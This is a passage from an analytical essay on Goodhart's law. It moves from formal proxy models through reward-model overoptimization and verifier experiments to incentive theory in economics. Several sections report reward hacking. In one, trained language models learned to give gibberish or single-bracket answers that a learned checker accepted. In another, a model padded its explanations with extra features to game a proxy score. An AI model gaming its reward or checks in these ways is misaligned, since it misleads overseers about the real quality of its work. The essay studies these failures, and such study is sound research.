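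Neth's theorem describes where the optimisation ends up, but not the path it takes or how soon the harm occurs. The model contains no uncertainty and no rivals who respond to the proxy. Actual Balance also allows the true value to fall from the start.

A commenter under Thomas and Kwa's post objected that every improvement in the model requires a trade-off. Someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason could be better off in every way by moving to the bed, and the commenter argued that the model has no room for such gains. This is partly right. A person at (2, 2) can raise x without lowering y, but only until the budget runs out, and nobody in the model discovers how to produce either feature using less of the budget. If the optimiser made such discoveries, the budget would grow, and the gains could outweigh the harm from maximising x alone, but they would have to be large. In Neth's example,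 the budget would have to grow from 20 to more than 65 before maximising x alone left the person at (3, 3) better off.

### When every feature is measurable

The features in these examples are missing from the proxy, and Neth says that limits on measurement are a good reason to study such cases. He adds that if people could measure every feature, it would be unclear why they should use proxies at all. But his distinction between three kinds of proxy suggests a reason to use them even then.

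A *subset proxy* leaves out some of the features that matter. Designers may omit a feature because it is hard to measure, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also mention designers' mistakes and the cost of engineering. A website might have excellent data on the diversity of its content but leave diversity out of its target because nobody expected the target to affect diversity.

A proxy can also include every feature but give them the wrong weights. Suppose the true value under Neth's budget is 9x + y, and somebody who doesn't know this maximises x + y. Moving from (4, 1) to the proxy's maximum at (3.32, 3.32) raises the proxy from 5 to 6.64 but lowers the true value from 37 to about 33.2. Even with exact measurements, the person gave up 0.68 units of x for 2.32 units of y, when each unit of x was worth nine times as much.

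A small error in a proxy's weights can be enough to keep an agent from its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward, M, for reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state with almost no reward. The proxy is correct everywhere except at a stepping stone on the way to the goal, where it gives a reward of M/20. If each round trip to the goal takes 100 steps, repeated trips yield roughly M/100 a step, while staying on the stepping stone yields M/20 a step. The agent therefore stays there and never reaches the goal, even though the proxy's reward for the goal is twenty times as large as its reward for the stepping stone.

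In a *correlated proxy*, the proxy and the true value depend on different features. Suppose someone cares only about x but maximises y, because the two have tended to rise together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted features still applies, since its proof requires only that the proxy rises with the features it includes. Under Neth's budget, maximising y leads to (0, 4.25), which leaves the person with no x. Neth suggests that this may explain why correlations disappear under pressure. The two can rise together while there is budget to spare, but once the budget is used up, more of one means less of the other. Measuring y more accurately would not help, but measuring x might, if the person could then make x the target.

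The strongest recent version of the mismatch reading also does not involve measurement. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an AI agent that maximises a fixed proxy for what its designer wants. The proxy and the true goal both assign a value to complete outcomes, so the proxy can depend on everything the goal depends on. The designer's problem is that human preferences are too complex to write down.

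Marklund and colleagues compare two robots designed without information about people's preferences. A robot whose behaviour depends on neither its surroundings nor anyone's wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result may look nothing like the world people live in. They define a catastrophe as any outcome below some threshold between these two outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something of value.

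The argument assumes that the present is far better than what an agent would bring about by pursuing an arbitrary goal. This assumption resembles Actual Balance, but applied to the whole world rather than to one omitted feature. It is plausible for an electricity grid, one of the examples given, because a working grid is much better than most things someone could do with its parts. It is less plausible where the status quo is close to worthless.

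### When a gap does harm

These results all rely on assumptions about the goal, and Stuart Armstrong explains why they have to. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), he distinguishes two claims, that a proxy differs from the goal and that maximising the proxy is bad for the goal. People usually mean both by Goodhart's law, but the first does not imply the second.

Armstrong imagines a factory that wants to make nails but maximises the number of straight pieces of metal. If it begins with 100 pieces, 90 of them nails, and ends with 1,000 pieces and no nails, the proxy rises tenfold while the goal falls to zero. A different, odd goal is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which differs from the proxy by the same amount in the opposite direction. That goal rises from 110 to 2,000. The gap between proxy and goal grows from 10 to 1,000 in both cases, even though the factory ruins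 the first goal and serves the second extremely well.

Nobody wants twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, so people dismiss that goal without noticing that they are using their knowledge of what factories are for. Someone who lacked that knowledge, and thought this goal as likely as the number of nails, would do best by maximising the number of pieces, because that proxy is exactly the average of the two goals.

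Armstrong's argument can be written as a test of whether maximising a proxy is worse than leaving things alone. Let V be the proxy and W the rest of the goal, so that the goal is V + W. Maximising V is worse if W falls by more than V rises. In Neth's example, V is x and W is y. Starting from (3, 3), maximising x raises it by 1.25 and lowers y by 3, so the person loses. Starting from (2, 2), it raises x by 2.25 and lowers y by 2, so the person gains.

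The test also shows that the proxy and the goal need not drift apart, though the mismatch reading is naturally described that way. At (3, 3), Neth's proxy understates the true value by 3. At (4.25, 0), the two are equal, because the optimiser has destroyed everything the proxy leaves out.

Maximising a proxy can't do much harm if the gap between the proxy and the goal is small everywhere. If the proxy V is never more than ε away from the goal, the state that maximises V is at most 2ε worse than the best state, because V can overrate the chosen state by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Why agent foundations*, the post's author uses this kind of reasoning to argue that Goodhart problems are "about generalization, not approximation". For example, a teacher can confirm that a test is a good guide to her pupils' knowledge in an ordinary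 year, but she may learn little from this about a year in which everyone drills for it.

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong considers which facts about goals make people afraid of proxies. One is diminishing returns. Suppose a life has 10 units each of friendship and fun, and somebody doubles the friendship by eliminating the fun. If the value of the life is the sum of the two, it stays at 20. If it is the sum of their square roots, it falls from 6.3 to 4.5. People expect disaster from a world with twice the friendship and no fun because they know their values are more like the second formula, while the target they write down is often more like the first.

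Armstrong hoped that an AI which knew only that maximising its proxy would be harmful could use this fact to behave better. A commenter doubted that this knowledge would help much, because the AI could look for another policy that scored very highly on the proxy and did just as much damage.

Another commenter gave an example in which someone values x + 2y but maximises x, starting at x = 2 and y = 10, with the sum of x and y limited to 20. The true value rises from 22 to 30 as x increases to 10, then falls to 20 as x increases to 20 and y drops to zero, so the person should have stopped at x = 10. If the person had valued 2x + y instead, the true value would have risen from 14 to 30 and then to 40, and stopping at x = 10 would have been a mistake. The proxy, the omitted feature and the budget are the same in both cases, so even with exact measurements of x and y, the person could not know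 when to stop without knowing which of the two matters more.

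## Tests in which the true goal is known

In the class example, the goal was certain because it was defined as knowledge of the 2,000 facts. Researchers have also defined the goal in tests with probability distributions, simulated worlds and language models. They use one formula as the goal, have an optimiser maximise a different one, and observe how the value of the first changes.

### Light and heavy tails

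El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ, the discrepancy, is everything else that affects the measure. They ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M as selection becomes stricter. If G and ξ are independent and both normal, this is the regressional mechanism, and G keeps rising with M. With other distributions, the result depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly large discrepancies become rare.

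Adult height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, since many people are a hundred times richer than the average. The power law is a common heavy-tailed distribution in which each doubling of a discrepancy's size makes it rarer by the same factor. The exponential distribution lies on the border between light and heavy tails.

Suppose the goal can take any value from 0 to 1, and an option scores at least 10. The discrepancy must be at least 9 if the option's goal value is 1, and at least 10 if it is 0. The score is good evidence about the goal only if a discrepancy of at least 9 is much more likely than one of at least 10. The table gives the ratio between these two probabilities for three kinds of discrepancy.

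| Discrepancy | Score of at least 4 | Score of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 43 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, 5.7 times rarer per doubling | 2.1 | 1.3 |

With normal discrepancies, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence of a high goal value. With exponential ones, the evidence stops improving, so the goal value levels off. With the power law, the evidence weakens, and by a score of 100 the ratio is only 1.03. So as selection becomes stricter, the goal value first rises and then falls back to the average of all the options, the same as choosing at random.

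How much this matters depends on the size of the discrepancy. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential examples, the typical discrepancy is so small that the goal levels off at about 0.99 out of a possible 1. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the options with the highest scores are nearly always excellent on the goal too.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where the goal and the measure become negatively correlated among the top scorers, as they do under the power law. Strict selection can then do worse on average than milder selection. But as long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal, even the strictest selection cannot do worse on average than choosing at random, because a higher goal value can only improve an option's chance of passing the threshold.

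Their numerical illustration drops the assumption of independence. A simulated recommender system shows a user 100 items. The user has a fixed underlying taste, but every item also pulls the user's preferences towards it. The items count for as much as the underlying taste after five recommendations, but the designer's model assumes that this takes 50. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 settings for the system at random and scored each one using both the true figure and the designer's. The true and modelled scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest modelled score had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting available. The designer's formula was right except for one wrongly estimated number, so this failure fits the measurability reading.

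### Benign, weak and strong forms

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence in general and define the outcomes by what happens to the goal in the limit of very strict selection.

| Outcome | The goal in the limit | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed discrepancy |
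| Benign | Reaches its maximum, though its correlation with the proxy fades to zero | Normal goal, normal discrepancy of smaller variance |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed discrepancy that is largest where the goal is lowest |

The meaning of "strong" differs between the two papers. The power-law case that the 2024 paper called strong counts as weak in the later one, because the goal falls back to its average rather than its minimum.

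In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal is never below 0 and averages 1, and options with a low goal value tend to have very large discrepancies. For one choice of the tail, options that score above a high threshold m have an average goal value of roughly 1/m². At a threshold of 10, that is about 0.01, a hundredth of the average under random choice. A lighter tail makes this worse. With the next lighter tail in the same family, the average is about 1/m³, or 0.001 at the same threshold, because an extreme score is then even more likely to come from an option with almost no goal value.

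Independent error is noise, and however extreme it is, at worst it makes selection no better than chance. Selection does worse than chance only when there is distortion. Neither paper's mathematics depends on whether the error ξ comes from a clerk's mistakes or from a feature that the measure was never meant to include.

### Random goals in simulated worlds

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied how often a proxy goes wrong when an agent learns by trial and error. They tested agents in grids, on a cliff edge where they might slip, in branching trees of choices, and in worlds with randomly generated rules for what each action did. In each world, the researchers drew two reward functions at random. They used the first as the true reward and blended it with the second in different proportions to make ten proxies, from nearly right to nearly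 unrelated.

The researchers varied optimisation pressure in two ways. In one, the agent earned a bonus for acting unpredictably, and the researchers gradually shrank the bonus. In the other, the agent chose actions at random but favoured those likely to score better on the proxy, and the researchers strengthened this preference. Both methods moved the agent from nearly random behaviour to nearly perfect maximisation of the proxy.

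In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward peaked and then fell. Most falls were small, but a few were large. In follow-up runs, mostly in the random worlds, the average fall was about 1 to 3 per cent of the distance between the worst and best possible behaviour, counting runs with no fall. The rewards were drawn at random, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the rewards that engineers write will fail. They show, however, that a wrong proxy often does no visible damage, even under full optimisation pressure.

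Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls geometrically. They describe each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. All the possible ways of behaving then form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in which behaviour can improve. An agent trained on the proxy moves in the proxy's direction until it meets a side, and after that it can only move along the side.

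In a simple case, suppose an agent can divide up to 10 hours between two activities, x and y. The proxy is 3x + y and the true reward is x + 2y. The agent starts with one hour of each. The most direct way to raise the proxy is to add three hours of x for every hour of y, until the hours run out at x = 7 and y = 3. The true reward has risen from 3 to 13. The agent can still raise the proxy by moving hours from y to x, until it reaches x = 10 and y = 0. This raises the proxy from 24 to 30 but lowers the true reward from 13 to 10.

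If the true reward had been 2x + y, which points in nearly the same direction as the proxy, it would have risen from 3 to 17 and then to 20. This is why the true reward fell less often in the experiments when the proxy was closer to it. The limit on hours works like the budgets in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and in Neth's examples.

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop the agent. Suppose the researchers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most 45 degrees, as it is for x + 2y. They can then stop the agent as soon as the proxy rises so slowly that some reward within that angle might be falling. In the example, the agent stops at x = 7 and y = 3. Stopping there avoids a loss of 3 units if the true reward is x + 2y, but forgoes a gain of 3 if it is 2x + y.

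In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of world. Even among the cases with a fall, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early helped only if the fall would have exceeded about a fifth of the whole range. The rule also requires a limit on the angle, which nobody can set without knowing something about the true reward.

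### A gold model and its imitators

Developers of language models cannot write a formula for a good answer, so many train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to earn a high score from it. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, which is expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaces the people with a reward model that has 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). This model's score is the true goal by definition, and the researchers call it the gold score. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies.

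The simplest way to apply pressure is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the model's usual answers, using a distance d that is the square root of a standard statistical measure of difference. The gold score follows the formula d(α − βd), where α is the rate at which the score rises at first and β determines how fast the gains wear off. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning the curve has a slightly different form, but it also rises and then falls.

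Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gains lasted longer. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Label noise cannot explain the fall, since the answer with the higher gold-model score was always labelled as better. Ordinary independent noise in the proxy cannot explain it either, for the same reason as in Neyman's trials. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal mechanism, because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on, such as much longer ones.

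Some later methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with another model's preferences used in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and measured the effect of more training data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score reached with each. This peak rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40 per cent when the data grow 500-fold. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth was slow under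 either formula.

Aouad and colleagues also added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The peak still followed the same kind of curve, though a little less closely. Their theory predicts this, because random errors average out with enough comparisons.

### Learned rewards and exact checks

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics problems. Checkers built from hand-written rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14 per cent of correct ones, typically because the answer was in an unexpected form. Language models used as checkers recognised more of these answers as correct.

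The researchers then trained one such checker further, and it became more accurate on a fixed set of answers. When they used it as a reward, it worked for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, the model whose judgement they treated as the truth, fell steeply. The language model in training had learned to give answers such as a single bracket or a page of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The rule-based checker, which was less accurate on the fixed set, agreed with GPT-4o throughout.

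Learned checkers do not always fail like this. One that gave verdicts without written reasoning also kept agreeing with GPT-4o. Adding an off-the-shelf language model to the rules raised average test accuracy from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong learned checker matters most where answers are hard to verify by rule.

Weaker substitutes for the true goal do worse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards for being confident and for agreeing with the majority of a model's own answers. After long training, the models scored well on these rewards without getting better at the tasks, except for some that already specialised in mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward gave partial credit for partly correct answers. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly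 correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

Huang and colleagues used another model's opinion as the truth, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a truth they could calculate. They wrote programs that allow or block an action, such as an AI agent's use of a tool, based on ten features of the request. With only 124,416 possible requests, a computer can work out exactly which features decide each one. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions. Its true score combined the share of its cited features that were decisive with the share of the decisive features that it cited.

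The researchers trained the same model on the exact score and on several degraded versions of it. The true score was 0.731 before training.

| Reward used in training | True score afterwards, by run |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Credit if the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Exact method, but with one rule missing from the program | 0.875, 0.840 |
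| Random errors in reading 5 per cent of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors in reading 15 per cent of features | 0.678, 0.648 |

The second reward, the proxy, gives full credit to any explanation that cites enough features to settle the decision. It doesn't penalize extra features, so the model learned to add them. In one case the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The proxy gives such an explanation full credit, but the true score is about 0.55 because only three-eighths of the cited features are relevant. At the end of training in the first run, the proxy score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667.

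The reward with a missing rule was also badly wrong, scoring the two trained models at 0.619 and 0.458 when their true scores were above 0.8. But it still ranked better explanations above worse ones nearly always, and the training method depends mostly on rankings. This is Armstrong's distinction again, since the gap between proxy and goal was large but did the goal no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors may even help, because scoring mediocre answers too low can speed up improvement by steering a model away from them.

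The effect of noise is harder to interpret. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that noise merely dilutes the training, because the models did not pad their explanations and were better than the noisy reward indicated. But when 15 per cent of features had errors, the true score ended below its starting point, about as low as with the padded explanations. Independent errors could not cause such a drop when selecting from a fixed list, but training changes the model at every step, so the model can lose abilities it began with.

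When the researchers repeated the work with different software and a second model, the reward that ignored padding did worse than the exact reward in all ten runs. The difference was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it.

### Which reading the tests favour

These tests confirm that Goodhart failures can occur even when there is a true goal, as the class example suggested. This removes one reason for believing the no-true-goal thesis but does not refute it, because declaring a formula to be the goal does not show that people outside the laboratory have a true goal. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment started out as a proxy, trained to predict what people would prefer. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between people's labels and what those people really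 want.

The calculated score had this problem too. When Arunkumar and colleagues tried their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, though the differences between models were within the margin of error. It cited nearly every feature, which happened to score well under the formula on those policies. The researchers looked beyond the overall score, their own official goal, to the share of cited features that mattered, and reported that the overall score had hidden the damage from padding. nostalgebraist predicted something close to this for any standard that someone examines closely enough.

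The tests' implications for the other two readings are less clear, because the experimenter could read the true goal and the optimiser could not. A defender of the measurability reading can say that the optimiser was in the same position as someone whose goal is hard to measure, and can point out that the failure disappeared when the optimiser received the exact score. A defender of the mismatch reading can reply that nobody had trouble measuring. Arunkumar and colleagues could calculate the true score of every explanation but chose to withhold it, and they calculated the proxy that ignored padding just as exactly. Karwowski and colleagues made their proxies by mixing in a random reward, which has nothing to do with measurement.

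The reply is right that once the optimiser has the wrong target, the damage depends on how the target differs from the goal and how much pressure the optimiser applies, whatever the reason for the difference. But the tests cannot establish why targets differ from goals in ordinary life, because the experimenters created most of the differences themselves. Success with the exact score doesn't show which reading is correct either, because using that score removes both the mismatch and the difficulty of measuring, as an exam on all 2,000 facts would.

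The reward-model experiments come closest to supporting the measurability reading, because the gap in them arose from too few comparisons. Collecting more comparisons narrowed that gap, though slowly, whereas more data would not have made the other reward penalise padding.

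## What measurement contributes to the failure

Unlike the laboratory experimenters, economists who study incentives start by explaining why targets differ from goals. An employer wants value from a worker, but a contract must be based on something that both of them, and if necessary a court, can observe. If they could all observe the value, the employer would pay for it directly and need no proxy.

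The measurability reading is strongest when it explains why anyone uses a proxy at all. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, complains that the older theory of incentives hid the problem by calling the worker's product "output", as though it were easy to measure. The symbol for output actually stood for everything the employer cared about except wages. Gibbons renames it the worker's "total contribution" and assumes that no court can enforce a contract based on it.

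*Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, an early essay by Manheim on Ribbonfarm, applies a similar argument well beyond pay and gives three reasons why metrics fail. A single number loses most of the detail of a complex system. It also doesn't show what causes what. Grades in one statistics course may predict grades in the next, but marking the first course more generously will not prepare anyone better for the second. Finally, people start to treat the number as the thing it measures, as they often do with IQ.

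Only the first of these is clearly a difficulty of measuring. The department that inflates its grades could have perfect information about what its students know and still misuse it. "Hard to measure" also covers several different problems. A measure may be noisy or distorted, it may miss part of what matters, or it may change the behaviour of the people being measured. These problems do different damage, and a better instrument does not fix all of them.

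### Noise and distortion

Suppose a worker puts effort e1 into one task and e2 into another. The value to the employer is e1 + e2, and the effort costs the worker (e1² + e2²)/2, so each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. The surplus is the value minus the cost of effort, and the salary determines how the worker and employer share it. The surplus is largest when the worker puts one unit of effort into each task, which produces a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1.

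The employer pays a salary plus b times some measure, and the worker doesn't mind risk. If the measure is e1 + e2 + noise, each unit of effort on either task earns the worker b, and the worker cannot affect the noise. The worker therefore adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost the worker b. When b is 1, the surplus is 1, however large the noise.

Now suppose the measure is 2·e1, with no noise. The worker earns 2b for each unit of effort on the first task and nothing for the second, so e1 = 2b and e2 = 0. The surplus is 2b − 2b².

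| Measure | b | e1 | e2 | Measured result | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 + e2 + noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 on average | 1 |
| 2·e1, exact | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2·e1, exact | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Doubling the bonus rate on the exact measure doubles the measured result but reduces the surplus to zero. The value rises from 1 to 2, but the cost of effort rises from 0.5 to 2, and the employer must cover that cost to keep the worker. At any higher rate, the employer and worker together would be better off if the worker did no work.

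Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by these two properties, with noise appearing as risk. Gibbons shows distortion as the angle between two arrows. One arrow represents what each task adds to value, here (1, 1), and the other what each adds to the measure, here (2, 0), so the angle is 45 degrees. With the best bonus rate, the employer and worker together get half the ideal surplus, because their share equals the square of the angle's cosine. The length of the second arrow doesn't matter, because if the measure were e1 instead of 2·e1, the employer could double the rate and get the same result. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, similarly defines distorted effort by its proportions across tasks, so the effort of someone who does half the ideal amount of every task is too low but not distorted.

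Past correlation between a measure and value is a poor guide to how well the two are aligned. Gibbons, drawing on Baker, points out that a firm's earnings and its share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, even though earnings don't reflect actions that pay off only in the long run. Suppose value is e1 + e2 + z and the measure is 2·e1 + z, where e1 and e2 are effort on two tasks and z is the state of the economy. As long as effort stays the same, value and the measure are perfectly correlated. An employer who paid for the measure because of this correlation would get no effort on the second task. Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise."

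Noise is harmless in the table only because the worker doesn't mind risk. A worker who does mind will want compensation for uncertain pay. In the usual formula, this compensation is ½rb²σ², where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If rσ² is 2, the compensation is b², and the surplus from the noisy measure becomes 2b − 2b². This is the same formula as for the exact but distorted measure, so the best bonus rate and the best surplus are again both 0.5.

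Someone who saw only the bonus and the surplus could not tell which problem the employer had. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) make a similar observation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which introduced the model with several tasks. If a worker can manipulate a measure that has no random error, the best bonus can be the same as for a noisy measure that nobody manipulates.

With the noisy measure, the worker puts half a unit into each task, which is too little but evenly divided. If the employer averages four independent readings, the variance falls to a quarter of its original value, and the best bonus rate and the surplus both rise to 0.8. With the distorted measure, the worker puts one unit into the first task and nothing into the second. Averaging doesn't help here because four readings of 2·e1 all give the same number.

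Distortion can occur even when there is only one task and the measure is right on average. In a 1992 article that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, Baker considers a worker who knows more than the employer about the circumstances of each action. Suppose that a unit of effort always adds 1 to value, but adds 2 to the measure on half of the days and nothing on the other half. On average, the measure equals the value of effort. But the worker can tell the days apart, and so works 2b on the first kind and not at all on the second. Over one day of each kind, the surplus is again 2b − 2b². Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the two models are mathematically equivalent, because effort on different kinds of day can be treated as different tasks.

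### Tasks that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of performance and workers respond strongly to bonuses. One of their examples is the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test.

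In the worked example, the worker neglects the second task because nobody pays for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that effort on one task can make effort on the other harder, as when both compete for the same school day. If the test measures basic skills exactly, the best bonus for a unit of basic skills is its value minus the value of the other teaching it displaces.

Suppose each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit of effort on thinking skills. If the two are equally valuable, the best bonus is 0.5 instead of 1. If thinking skills are three times as valuable, the calculation gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is a fine for good scores. Teachers could easily avoid the fine by lowering scores on purpose, so the best practical bonus is zero, and even a perfectly reliable test is useless as a target. The calculation assumes that teachers would teach some thinking skills without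 a bonus, since otherwise there would be none to displace. If the two kinds of teaching made each other easier, the best bonus would be higher than 1.

Their most extreme case is a homeowner who wants a contractor to work carefully and finish on time, but can check only whether the work is on time. The contractor is happy to work up to a certain number of hours, say 40, and doesn't care how they are divided. Suppose the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on care and the hours spent on speed. For a fixed fee, the contractor will spend 20 hours on each, as asked, and the value will be 20. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will spend all the time on speed, and the value will fall to zero. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

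Such a sudden collapse requires a contractor who is completely indifferent to careful work. One who took even a little pride in it would ignore a very small bonus. But Holmstrom and Milgrom report a pattern that fits the argument. Bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction and surprisingly rare in home remodelling. They think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, though they mention another plausible explanation, that homeowners change their plans too often for a deadline to hold. MIT Sloan reports Holmstrom's more general advice that low incentives, or none, might be best when a task is hard to measure.

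Noise alone can produce this kind of neglect. Suppose the employer has a separate, undistorted measure of each task, exact for the first and noisy for the second, and rσ² for the second is 3. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best rates are 1 for the first task and 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 for the second. The worker then puts four times as much effort into the first task as into the second, although the employer values both equally. Paying the full rate for both would be worse, because compensating the worker for the risk would reduce the surplus to −0.5. As the noise grows, the second rate approaches zero, and Holmstrom and Milgrom treat an unmeasurable task as one with infinite noise.

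The measurability reading is right here. When one measure is imprecise, a sensible employer writes a distorted contract, and a more precise measure would remove the distortion. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) describes the same bias in managers' contracts and argues that raising the incentive on the badly measured part would only encourage gaming.

An employer can also reduce the distortion without better measurement. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) show in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that when companies want both profit and social impact but can measure profit better, it may be best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than the investors do. In the worked example, suppose the measure is still 2·e1, but the worker gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of effort on the second task. The worker does one unit of it unpaid, a bonus rate of 0.5 produces one unit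 of the first task, and the surplus is 1 even without counting the satisfaction, although the measure is as distorted as before. But the employer has to find such a person, and applicants have a good reason to claim that they care.

### A perfect instrument for the second task

When a measure records only the first task, the obvious remedy is to measure the second one too. Suppose the employer buys an instrument that records e2 exactly. It can then pay 0.5 for each unit of the old measure and 1 for each unit of e2. The worker puts one unit of effort into each task, and the surplus is 1, the highest possible. Thiele notes that, in general, an employer with enough suitable measures can remove distortion entirely.

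But the employer could choose the right rate for e2 only because the example specified what the second task was worth. Suppose that task is worth w per unit and the employer pays v. The worker then chooses e2 = v, which adds wv − v²/2 to the surplus. This is highest when v = w, and any error in v reduces it by half the square of the error.

| True worth of e2, w | Rate paid, v | Surplus from the second task | Best possible |
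|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the employer would have done better without the instrument. This happens whenever the employer pays more than twice what the task is worth. Paying too little is safer, since it always beats paying nothing, but it still loses some of the instrument's potential benefit. The instrument is perfect in every row, so these losses come from wrong weights.

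Brickley and Zimmerman studied a real case of this trade-off, mentioned by Thiele, at the University of Rochester's business school. In the early 1990s, the school changed how it evaluated and rewarded its faculty. Teaching improved significantly, and research output declined. Whether the school gained depends on how many good lectures are worth one lost article, and measuring lectures and articles more accurately would not answer that.

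Some organisations could find the weights by further measurement. A company that wants only profit could vary bonuses across branches and see which branches made the most money. Gibbons concedes in a footnote that his model is odd because nobody in it observes the worker's total contribution, even though the employer eventually receives it. If the company could trace profit to each worker, even very noisily, it could base the pay of workers who don't mind risk directly on profit, without knowing the weights.

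A school has no single total, like a company's profit, that sums up how well it is doing. It could ask parents how much arithmetic they would give up for more curiosity, but many would only form a preference as they answered. The view that Goodhart's law is about measurement is therefore most convincing when the goal has a single total that someone can eventually record, and the only problem is that the figure arrives late or is noisy.

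### When people know someone is measuring them

In lecture slides on the multitask problem, Holmstrom (2018) lists easily manipulated measures as a related case, separate from measures that are misaligned with the objective. Manipulation requires somebody who responds to the measure, so physicists rarely have this problem. In *An analysis of Goodhart's law toward a shared conceptual framework of measurement*, Mari and Ruffini (2018) ask what this difference from physics means for the law. They start from the view that a good measurement describes an object's state at the moment of measurement, reliably enough for its purpose.

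A thermostat is a counterexample to the familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. When someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, temperature becomes a target, but the thermometer still measures it as well as before. The familiar wording is therefore false as a general law.

Goodhart's own sentence fits this example better. A working thermostat runs the heater hard on cold days and barely on mild ones, keeping the room at 20 degrees. The relationship between heating and room temperature therefore disappears from the records, as it did for the central bank's indicator and inflation. Mari and Ruffini treat the two wordings as versions of one law, but the thermostat is a counterexample only to the modern version.

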